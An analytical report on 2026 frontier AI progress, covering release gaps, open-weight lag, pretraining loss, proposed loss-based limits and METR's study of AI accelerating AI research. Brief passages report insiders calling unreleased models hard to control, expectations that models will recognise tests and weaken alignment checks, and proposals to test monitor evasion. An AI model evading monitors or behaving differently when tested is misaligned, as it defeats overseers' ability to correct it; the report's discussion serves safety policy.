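Serving cost also affects whether developers release a model. Larger models generally need more computation, and every developer has a limited number of chips. If a new model needs ten times as much computation per request, the same chips can answer only a tenth as many requests. A company might spend thousands of dollars on one famous theorem, but it can't spend that much on every subscriber. One solution is distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller, cheaper model on the outputs of a larger one.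 dprkay suggests that distillation from the larger Mythos models partly explains the recent rapid gains of Anthropic's Opus models. If so, the public can benefit from a model without having access to it. Outsiders can't tell how often cost is the deciding factor, because they don't have figures for what unreleased models cost to run.

Developers also want to keep their advantages from competitors. Anthropic told METR that it redacted the assessment to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The advantage may be the model itself, and AI Frontiers asks why a company would sell rivals a tool that could speed up their research. It gives the example of a Google coding assistant, trained on the company's own data, that only employees can use. This incentive strengthens as models get better at research, so the release gap could widen even if testing becomes faster and chips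 cheaper.

Developers can also withhold a finished model for safety reasons, as with Anthropic's pause on general release of new advanced models in November 2026. If a company stops releasing models but keeps improving them internally, the gap grows throughout the pause. At 29 points a year, each month would add about 2.4 points, more than the gap in either pair on METR's chart.

### The Axios report

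Mills reported in Axios on 24 November 2026 that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest models could be safe to release. The report relied on more than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with the internal debates. They called the unreleased models "far more powerful" than the public ones and said they were difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. Some insiders thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely.

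An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility began in training. The spokesperson added that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even if doing so had drawbacks, and that it had already delayed pretraining of a recent model to improve security. In the replies Axios published, neither spokesperson disputed that the companies had much stronger models than the public could use.

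The report is better evidence of a serious internal disagreement than of the gap's size. It gives no scores or training dates for the unreleased models, so "far more powerful" could mean a few months of progress or much more. Readers can't tell how senior the sources were or how many had used the models themselves. Worried employees may also be more willing than others to talk to a reporter. Even so, the account of the debate is hard to dismiss because more than two dozen people described it.

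Part of that debate is about whether to keep future frontier models internal permanently. Companies could still sell products for business, science or mathematics that draw on a model's abilities. The case for keeping models internal is that people can't misuse a model they can't access, and the developer doesn't have to rely on filters to stop misuse by millions of users.

In 2025, more than a year before the Axios report, AI Frontiers argued against keeping models hidden because they can still be stolen or behave dangerously inside the company, where the public, policymakers and outside auditors can't see the danger. Keeping models internal would also give a few companies sole use of the best research tools. AI Frontiers did see a benefit in a temporary delay, during which cybersecurity firms could use a new model to find and fix software flaws before attackers had anything as good. A model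 kept entirely secret can't provide that benefit, because defenders have no access to it.

### Is talk of hidden models just marketing?

Companies have a reason to hint at extraordinary models that nobody else can examine. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that in early November 2026 Anthropic was preparing for what could be the biggest stock-market launch in history. It also notes that most information about AI and its risks has come from the companies themselves. Alpöge announced the Riemann proof that month. He called the timing "horrible" but said he could not live with waiting even longer, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Researcher Claims to Solve Riemann Problem With Claude* (2026).

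Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms by fixed rules, so nobody has to trust Anthropic, Alpöge or Claude. But people still need to confirm that the code states the Riemann hypothesis correctly and that the proof contains no hidden assumptions. After several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the day after its announcement. Claude's August result also came with a computer-checkable proof, and two outside experts, Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston, examined the paper.

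OpenAI's manuscripts are harder to judge as a group. About 45% came with computer-checkable code, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), so mathematicians have to check the rest by reading them. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error.

A verified proof shows that a theorem is true, but not how much of the work the mathematician did, how many attempts failed or how much computing power the successful one needed. Companies also choose which results to announce and have a strong incentive to pick the best ones.

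Other abilities are harder for outsiders to check. Lorica notes that METR reviewed performance data on Anthropic's unreleased models but did not have unrestricted access to the models. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, although METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. The marketing objection is therefore a good reason to distrust vague claims about a model's power, especially in fields where outsiders can't test them, but it does little to weaken the evidence that unreleased models have achieved remarkable results in mathematics.

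### How far behind are open-weight models?

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's filters. Safeguards on closed models, which companies hold on their own computers, can therefore keep an ability out of general circulation only until open-weight models catch up.

The newest estimate is that the best open-weight model is about three months behind public closed models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took the scores of leading open-weight models on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index and found when a public closed model had first matched each one. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

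These figures grow by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. Among earlier models, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release and DeepSeek-R1 was 130, so the lag at release has varied a good deal without clearly shrinking.

Other estimates are longer. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026, and an average gap of 8 points on its index. At the long-run rate of 14 points a year, 8 points would take nearly seven months. One likely reason the figures differ is that the frontier advances in jumps. A big new closed model widens the gap in points immediately, but the lag in months grows only as time passes. Converting between points and months therefore gives only rough estimates.

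The lag also varies by skill. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reports that the leading open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind in cyberattack and related skills.

All these estimates compare open-weight models with closed models the public can use, and Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Estimating how far open-weight models are behind the strongest unreleased model therefore requires adding the release gap. Kimi K3.1 Pro would be a little under four months behind if that gap were three weeks, and about ten months behind if it were as long as GPT-4's wait for release.

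## Why do developers expect the next models to be more capable?

Developers expect the next models to be more capable partly because they have often trained the next one already, at least through its first stage, and can see how good it is. Otherwise, they extrapolate from earlier training. As developers put more computation into training, a model's average error in predicting text falls along a smooth curve, and models with lower error have usually been able to do more. In November 2026, OpenAI published its record of that error, which had fallen several times faster since early 2026 than in the years before. The record is good evidence that the next models will be more capable, but much weaker evidence of when that will happen and almost no evidence of which new abilities they will have.

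### What pretraining loss measures

Pretraining loss is also called log-perplexity or cross-entropy loss. Raschka (2026) explains the calculation in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. A tester gives the model a text and looks up the probability it assigned to each token (a word or part of a word) that came next. The tester takes the natural logarithm of each probability, reverses its sign and averages the results. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it 100% would have a loss of zero.

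A loss of 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability of 37% for the right token, and a loss of 0.76 to 47%. Small differences in loss compound over a long text. If a model's loss falls by 0.06, the probability it gives to a whole passage of 1,000 tokens rises by a factor of about 10^26.

Loss also measures compression. A program that predicts a text well can store it in less space, because it needs to record only what it failed to predict. At a loss of 0.99, each token takes about 1.43 bits to store, and at 0.76 about 1.10. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, considers compression the core of modern AI. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that most other techniques only harness the intelligence that comes from training a compressor on a vast amount of data.

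### Forecasting loss from smaller runs

A scaling law is a formula for how loss falls as training compute grows. A common version is

L(C) = aC^b + c

where L is the loss and C is the training compute. Researchers find a, b and c by fitting the formula to the results of smaller training runs. The exponent b is negative, so the first term shrinks as compute grows. The constant c is the irreducible loss, which no amount of compute can remove, because some of any text is unpredictable. Even an excellent programmer can't always guess what name a colleague will give a variable.

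If a is 0.5, b is −0.05 and c is 0.5, and compute is measured in multiples of a small run, the small run ends with a loss of 1.0. Ten times the compute lowers the loss to about 0.95, a hundred times to 0.90, and ten thousand times to 0.82. Each tenfold increase removes 11% of the loss remaining above c, so each further gain takes more compute and is slightly smaller.

OpenAI tried this on GPT-4. According to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), researchers fitted the formula to models trained by the same method with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after the main run began, and without looking at its partial results, they forecast GPT-4's final loss on code from OpenAI's internal codebase, which they had kept out of the training data. The forecast closely matched the actual loss. A company that can do this knows roughly how well a model will predict before paying for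 the full run.

The formula holds only while the data and training recipe stay the same. Improving either gives a new curve, usually a lower one, and developers can't predict from the old runs how much lower it will be. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, estimated these gains by training small models on different combinations of public datasets and recipes from 2019 to 2025. They found that better data made training 12 times as efficient over that period, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, a 2025 developer needed about one forty-fourth of the compute that a 2019 developer needed for the same result. Their runs used at most 10^19 operations, one ten-millionth of the 10^26 in California's definition of a frontier model, so the proportions may differ at the frontier. But the experiment illustrates why developers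 expect progress even in a year when they can't buy many more chips.

### Pachocki's argument

On 22 November 2026, Pachocki published the losses of 13 OpenAI models, all measured on the same set of the company's own code. The table gives the values reported in *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) and *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), and the typical probability each value implies.

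| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4o, o1 and o3 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 41% |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 42% |
| A model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |
| The range Pachocki discusses next | about 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% |

The chart also includes an unnamed internal model with a lower loss than GPT-6.2 Astra, as Mowshowitz points out in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). So OpenAI had already measured the next step down the curve when Pachocki wrote.

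Pachocki extrapolates from earlier models, which gained new abilities as loss fell. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) summarises this progression, from fluent conversation with GPT-3.5 to research mathematics at a loss of about 0.76. Pachocki believes that surprising new abilities emerge mainly through progress on compression. Because loss is still falling, he expects "further transformative capabilities" at about 0.68 to 0.70. He also thinks a burst of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027.

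Pachocki acknowledges that he can't predict everything about the coming abilities, and writes that "we may not be testing for them today" (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). He also expects today's main methods of checking a model's alignment to work less well, and models to get better at recognising when they are being tested or trained.

The scaling law's formula contains no point, at 0.70 or elsewhere, at which a new skill appears. Pachocki chose the range by extrapolating from recent progress, so the argument's strength depends on how regularly new abilities have followed lower loss and on how long the recent fall in loss continues.

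### How fast is loss falling?

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, plots OpenAI's loss figures against the models' release dates and fits two straight lines that meet at February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The fit excludes the unreleased internal model.

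Lowering loss from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about 2.7 years at the old rate (0.06 ÷ 0.022) and a little under five months at the new one. Reaching 0.68, the far end of Pachocki's range, would take more than three and a half years at the old rate and about six months at the new one. At the new rate, loss falls by about 0.12 in nine months, roughly the whole difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.5.

With only 13 models, a few recent ones determine the steeper line. METR later widened its estimate of the speed-up to between four and ten times, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). At four to ten times the old rate of 0.022, the step from 0.76 to 0.70 would take between three and eight months.

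A straight line also can't continue forever, because loss can't fall below the floor, c. Nobody knows what c is for OpenAI's code, and Pachocki lists this among the difficulties with using loss as a measure. With the exponent of −0.05 from the earlier example, going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about 16 times the compute if the floor were 0.30, but about seven million times if it were 0.65. In the second case, the company would have to find a better method instead. We can't tell from the smooth fall so far which case is closer to the truth.

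### Why did the fall speed up?

Some of the break could come from the measurement. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's graph is an artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that it used a small set of code. Mowshowitz doubts that the shape is an artefact but accepts that it could be.

One possible cause is a change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. OpenAI switched to a new one between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and its figures may not correct for the change. The new tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, so it tends to produce fewer, longer tokens, each of which is harder to predict. If a passage has a total loss of 900 over 1,000 tokens, the average is 0.90. If another tokenizer cuts the passage into 950 tokens with the same total loss, the average rises to about 0.95, even though the model predicts the passage equally well. This could have hidden some progress after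 GPT-4, making the flat stretch look flatter than it was. But the switch came in 2024, so it can't by itself explain a fall that began in 2026.

The choice of text is a more serious problem. A developer that trains its newer models on more code, or on code more like its own, will lower their loss on this test without improving them as much elsewhere. Similarly, Patel and Han decided against comparing their models by loss on a fixed dataset because the models had learned from different data. OpenAI's training data has surely changed since 2022 too.

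Release dates can also distort the slope. OpenAI held GPT-4 for about seven months before releasing it. If it now releases models sooner after pretraining, the chart shows faster yearly progress than OpenAI actually made.

These effects may exaggerate the break, but they probably didn't create all of it. OpenAI's models also became much better at mathematics and cyberattacks in 2026, and those improvements don't depend on how anyone measured loss.

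A more ordinary explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) argues that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Around March 2026, it finished a model code-named Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems and applied the human research it had accumulated over those two years. It also had far more computing power than it had been using, so it could follow up with several larger runs in quick succession. gw estimates that Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra came five to six months apart, which would allow time for this, since outsiders usually estimate that a company's biggest runs take three to four months. gw isn't certain that the account is true but calls it the hypothesis to beat, and criticises METR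 for leaving it out.

If gw is right, the new rate is temporary, because a company can use up a backlog of ideas only once and can keep enlarging its training runs only as fast as it gets more chips. In that case, it is fairer to average over the slow and fast periods. Loss fell by 0.23 in about four years, from 0.99 in 2022 to 0.76 by late 2026, or a little under 0.06 a year. At that pace, the step from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about a year. That is a more defensible central guess than 2.7 years or five months, although it too assumes that past progress predicts future progress.

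Anthropic's figures partly support gw's account. Its loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's. According to Techkoll, METR thinks this may be partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was fairly flat. Anthropic would then have had less to catch up on. But if Anthropic did speed up, OpenAI's backlog can't be the whole explanation. Other possible causes include better data, larger training runs and the growing share of AI research done by AI.

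Larger training runs are probably not the main cause of capability gains at Anthropic. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December that the company had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Faisal reports that outsiders had assumed much more, so forecasts of capability based only on chip purchases can be badly wrong. If McCandlish's figure counts everything California's SB 53 counts, those models do not meet the law's definition of a frontier model.

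### Why don't capability indices show the same break?

The rate at which loss falls changed sevenfold, but METR found no matching break around early 2026 in either the Epoch Capabilities Index or its own METR Capability Index. If lower loss makes models more capable, capability tests should show such a break. METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich proposed an explanation in a note dated 5 December 2026, which Techkoll describes.

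METR's researchers suggest that models differ in how well they use additional output, as well as in loss. Suppose two models have the same loss, and both may write 50,000 tokens of working before answering. If one explores several approaches and checks its results while the other gets stuck and repeats itself, the first will score far higher on a benchmark that allows long answers, as both indices do. The researchers think that OpenAI's models have differed over time in the balance between low loss and good use of long output. The index could therefore have risen steadily even though the causes changed, with longer reasoning producing most of the gains while loss was flat and better pretraining contributing more in 2026.

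This is still a hypothesis, and METR warned that such notes get less review than its reports. Loss on OpenAI's code may instead have become a worse guide to general ability, or the indices may be too coarse to show the change so soon. Under any of these three explanations, it is unsafe to infer a sevenfold speed-up in capability from a sevenfold speed-up in loss.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a comment thread still active in late 2026, nostalgebraist notes that capability indices show the frontier's rate of progress roughly doubling in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models arrived. That speed-up was specific to OpenAI. The rate for Anthropic's models did not roughly double until late 2025. On this reading, each company sped up once, perhaps when it began large-scale reinforcement learning, and the frontier as a whole did not double its pace twice. Steady progress at the new,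 faster rate is then a reasonable expectation, but the speed-ups alone are no reason to expect another doubling.

In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, every measure showed progress accelerating in 2024 except an index built from WeirdML V2, a programming benchmark that gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers hadn't focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions. If so, the next model may improve a lot at whatever its developer trains it to do and only modestly at other things.

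### What loss leaves out

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same pretraining loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the capability index. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, used this comparison in his reply to Pachocki. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) likewise attributes much of the 22-point gain to reinforcement learning. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show the same pattern, with nearly identical losses and scores of 130, 133 and 140.

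Reinforcement learning changes what a model does with its knowledge. During pretraining, a model may learn both the correct way to do a proof and many incorrect ways, since its training text contains them all. Reinforcement learning favours the ways that work, along with habits such as checking for mistakes and starting again. Developers measure loss before reinforcement learning, so it doesn't reflect this change. Pachocki accepts that reasoning step by step doesn't lower a model's loss.

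GPT-4.5 has a lower loss (0.876) than o3 but scores only 137, 12 points below it. OpenAI built GPT-4.5 mainly by enlarging pretraining, without the training in reasoning that o3 received. GPT-4o is a fairer comparison because it also lacked that training, and GPT-4.5 beats it by 10 points. Lower loss did bring more ability, as Pachocki would expect, but reinforcement learning brought more than twice as much over the same period. Faisal quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound".

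The flat stretch in OpenAI's chart is a longer example of the same pattern. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, except in the larger GPT-4.5. Loss alone would have shown almost no progress in that time, yet OpenAI's models learned to reason through olympiad mathematics.

Pachocki's claim about the main source of new abilities therefore looks too strong for 2023 to 2025. But there is now more reason to expect better models, because developers can improve them through both pretraining and reinforcement learning, and can continue with one if the other stalls. The two may also help each other. Raschka describes pretraining as giving a model knowledge that later training teaches it to use, so the same reinforcement learning may achieve more with a better pretrained model. Pachocki's argument includes no equally well-tested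 formula for reinforcement learning, so the combined result is harder to forecast than loss.

### Can anyone predict which abilities will appear?

Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI's researchers forecast not only its loss but also how often it would solve problems in HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. They based the HumanEval forecast on models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. They left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecast was very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as accurate for the others, although GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems.

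The method worked only for problems that every smaller model could solve at least once, given many attempts. It could therefore predict how quickly a weak ability would improve, but not when a new one would appear. OpenAI also reported a task, Hindsight Neglect, on which extrapolation would have predicted the wrong direction. The task tests whether a model can judge a bet by its odds rather than its outcome. Larger models had done worse on it than smaller ones, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

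Researchers call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones acquire it abruptly, like the three-digit addition that Ganguli and colleagues described. Sceptics argue that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the task. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model gets credit only if it gets every step right. As its accuracy on each step rises from 50% to 80% to 95%, its success rate on the whole task rises from 0.1% to 11% to 60%. The skill improves gradually, but a graph of the success rate looks like a sudden leap. The HumanEval forecast avoided this by using the logarithm of the success rate, which in this example is ten times the logarithm of the accuracy on one step.

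Scores on multiple-choice tests can jump too. A model's probability for the right answer may rise smoothly for a long time, but its score on the question changes only when that probability overtakes its probability for a tempting wrong answer.

The sceptics explain many jumps well, but the jumps still matter for capability thresholds because most thresholds concern whole tasks. An attacker who completes nine of ten necessary steps still has no working weapon, so the relevant score is the one for the whole task, which is the score that jumps. To forecast it, a developer would need to know all the steps, test each one separately and work out how accuracy on each changes with loss and with reinforcement learning. That may be possible for a danger that specialists have already broken down into steps, but it is impossible for an ability nobody has thought of.

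In Don't Worry About the Vase, Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of advanced AI development, as saying of OpenAI's chart that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. Yudkowsky's remark is fair for specific new abilities, though researchers have had some success in predicting average scores across many easy tasks. Pachocki also acknowledges that he doesn't know which abilities will appear at 0.70. A safety team that hears its next model will reach 0.70 therefore knows to prepare for something new, but not whether the model will cross a threshold for biological weapons or cyberattacks.

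### Pachocki's common limits

Pachocki expects powerful abilities that he can't name, so he proposes that developers agree on "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. Each developer would commit not to cross a limit until researchers' ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other models read an AI's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Later limits and milestones would follow the first. He also wants developers to agree, by the time anyone first uses models in the next range of loss, on how to evaluate those models and look for flaws in their safety cases.

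Loss is useful for setting a limit because a developer can use the scaling law to forecast it. Before an expensive run, a company can know that the model will probably cross the limit, and can cancel or shrink the run. It can't test a model for dangerous abilities until the model exists. A limit on loss also accounts for improvements in algorithms and data, which a limit on training compute would miss. Ajeya Cotra of METR called loss a natural metric to track and limit.

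A single limit on loss per token would be unfair because developers use different tokenizers. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token and would make them look closer to the limit than OpenAI models of equal ability. Several OpenAI employees replied that Pachocki hadn't proposed a specific rule and that adjusting for tokenizers was easy. They are probably right about the adjustment, since a tester can divide the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens. Developers would also have to measure their models on a shared text that none of them had trained on.

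Deliberate cheating would be harder to prevent. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a highly capable model that never uses the letter Z. Because it assigns zero probability to every token containing a Z, its loss on any text containing that letter is infinite, and it complies with any limit on how low loss can go. Auditors would easily catch that trick, but a company could use subtler ones, or change its training objective in ways that make it unclear what counts as cheating.

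Researchers could also keep discovering better methods while a limit is in force. Larsen and colleagues warn that this would build up a stock of unused progress. If the limit then ended, a company broke it, or thieves stole the methods, capabilities could jump almost to where they would have been without any limit. They also find it plausible that further reinforcement learning alone would be enough to turn existing pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher. They still support the proposal because a limit would provide more time, and because developers could amend a flawed standard more easily than agree on one from scratch. They would like it much more if it also restricted the build-up of unused methods.

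Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, thinks that limiting the capability of finished models is the wrong approach. He would rather cap the computing power companies use or require a delay before they deploy a model.

### Kaplan's reply

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026), Kaplan welcomed OpenAI's data and published Anthropic's own loss curve in return. The curve runs from Claude 1 to Anthropic's latest internal models, and its lowest point is the most capable system the company uses internally, which isn't available to the public. Loss falls over time, as it does at OpenAI. The two companies used different data and units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable, and they don't show which company is ahead.

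Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool and agrees that it can forecast how capable a model will be after pretraining, but he objects to basing a limit on it. A loss limit of 0.88, for example, would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. It would also reward developers for doing less pretraining and more reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. He also warns, as do Larsen and colleagues, that companies could find better ways to train while they wait.

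Kaplan lists drawbacks that a complete system of limits would have to address. Faisal presents this as a verdict that Pachocki's limit would not work, which is stronger than Kaplan's own wording. Pachocki had already proposed combining loss with other measurements, and the two scientists mostly disagree about which measurement should come first.

Kaplan's alternative, as Faisal describes it, is for developers to track a capability score taken after reinforcement learning, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index. They would also test directly whether a model can evade the systems that monitor it, and measure how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the companies would check the figures for models that nobody else can access.

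These measurements are closer to the dangers that concern both men, and by them o3 would have ranked as more capable than GPT-4.5. But developers can take the first two measurements only once a model exists, and by then their own staff may be using it. A limit on forecast loss could stop a training run before it starts. Using both would cover more than either alone. A company could use the loss forecast to decide whether a run needs extra precautions, and tests after reinforcement learning to decide what it may do with the resulting model.

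## Is AI now speeding up the development of AI?

AI is probably speeding up the development of AI, at least at Anthropic. METR estimates that the company's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, and it attributes most of the current speed-up to AI. Outsiders can't fully check either judgement, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Researchers also disagree about whether the pace will keep rising.

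### The feedback argument

A developer's own researchers can use its strongest model before anyone else. If the model makes them faster, the next model arrives sooner. That model is better at research, so it speeds up work on the one after it. In the extreme form of this process, AI improves itself with little human help, which people in the field call recursive self-improvement.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into three stages. A more capable model supplies more research labour. That labour adds to the total research effort, which also includes the computing power for experiments. The added effort then produces a more capable model. If all three stages are strong enough, progress keeps accelerating even if the company gets no more chips. If one is weak, the company may still move faster, but the acceleration fades.

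If AI speeds up AI development, the gap between unreleased and public models can widen even if developers take no longer to release each model. For example, if a company needs two months to test and launch a model, the public is a third of a generation behind when a new generation arrives every six months, but a whole generation behind when one arrives every two months.

### What could limit the loop

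Researchers need chips and time to test their ideas. Even if a model writes the code for an experiment in a minute, a two-week training run still takes two weeks. According to Davidson, some economists take the strictest view, that the scarcer input sets the pace, so extra labour achieves little unless computing power grows faster too. Davidson thinks Anthropic's recent speed-up rules out that view, but that a shortage of computing power could still slow the company later. Some algorithms may also work only in very large training runs, and researchers could discover those only as fast as they can enlarge the runs.

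Diminishing returns are another limit, because researchers find the easy improvements first and faster research uses them up sooner. Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a company must therefore keep increasing its research labour just to maintain a faster pace. The human workforce grows at roughly its old rate, so the extra labour has to come from AI that helps more and more.

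A large speedup in one part of the work leads to a smaller speedup in overall AI progress. According to *My picture of the present in AI*, engineering is only part of research labour, labour is only one input to better algorithms, and better algorithms account for perhaps 60% to 80% of AI progress. The rest comes from larger training runs and more data. If the share from algorithms is 70%, doubling the rate at which they improve would make overall progress 1.7 times as fast (0.3 + 0.7 × 2).

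Better models bring in more revenue, which can ease the limit on chips by paying for more computing power. This second loop is slower, since companies have to wait for chips and data centres. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that frontier companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annualised eightfold rate in 2026.

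### How much faster do researchers work?

The most quoted figure comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Output had been flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026, when models could work alone for longer. The company warned that the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality.

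Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to convert that number into research output. If each line of code is as good as before, standard economic models imply that coding agents alone more than double a researcher's output. Others at METR disagree, and Anthropic doubts that the quality has stayed the same.

Staff estimates are higher. In an informal poll in spring 2026, Anthropic employees estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt wrote that, on one straightforward reading, AI help would have to be as valuable as having every technical employee work four hours for each hour that passes, in meetings and thinking as well as coding. He considered that very unlikely. By November, according to Cotra, informal reports from staff had reached about twelvefold.

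Such polls are poor evidence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the automated-research section of Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. One reason was that the report relied on a staff survey with a small sample, coarse questions and framing that could sway the answers. METR's earlier research had also found that people answer such questions inaccurately.

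METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports an experiment that avoids these problems. Researchers randomly assigned participants to one of two Claude models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave them eight hours to make a model-training script run faster. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. That figure excludes any speed-up from Opus 4.6 over working without AI. But the study was a pilot with a single task, and that task suits AI unusually well because success can be easily measured by timing the script.

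### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is the most thorough outside study of the question so far. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that from 12 August to 29 October, METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

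According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR worked from records and interviews, and neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. It did get their benchmark scores and the date each became available to most employees. Using those dates, METR could place models that Anthropic never released on the same timeline as public ones.

Most of the METR staff involved concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR wrote that it would not be surprised if the rate were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the capability index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

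The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may be too low, which would make its later rise look steeper than it was, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Scores on many of the benchmarks are also close to the maximum, so they distinguish poorly among the newest models.

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. It thinks other factors probably contributed when the speed-up began in late 2025, and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. People still direct the research. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers described "signs of life". Lorica notes that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that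 would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

The material Anthropic redacted includes measurements from intermediate stages of development, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, so readers can't see why METR expects no bottleneck or why it credits AI with 80%. The redacted evidence may not be decisive, because METR wrote that much of it had "multiple plausible interpretations" and that researchers at both organisations remained significantly uncertain.

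METR disclosed that, partway through the process, Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR also disclosed that one member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. It acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions.

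METR's judgement still deserves considerable weight because METR controlled its own methods and conclusions and saw far more than any other outsider. Mowshowitz also reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes confirmation bias less likely.

### The index trend and Mythos Preview

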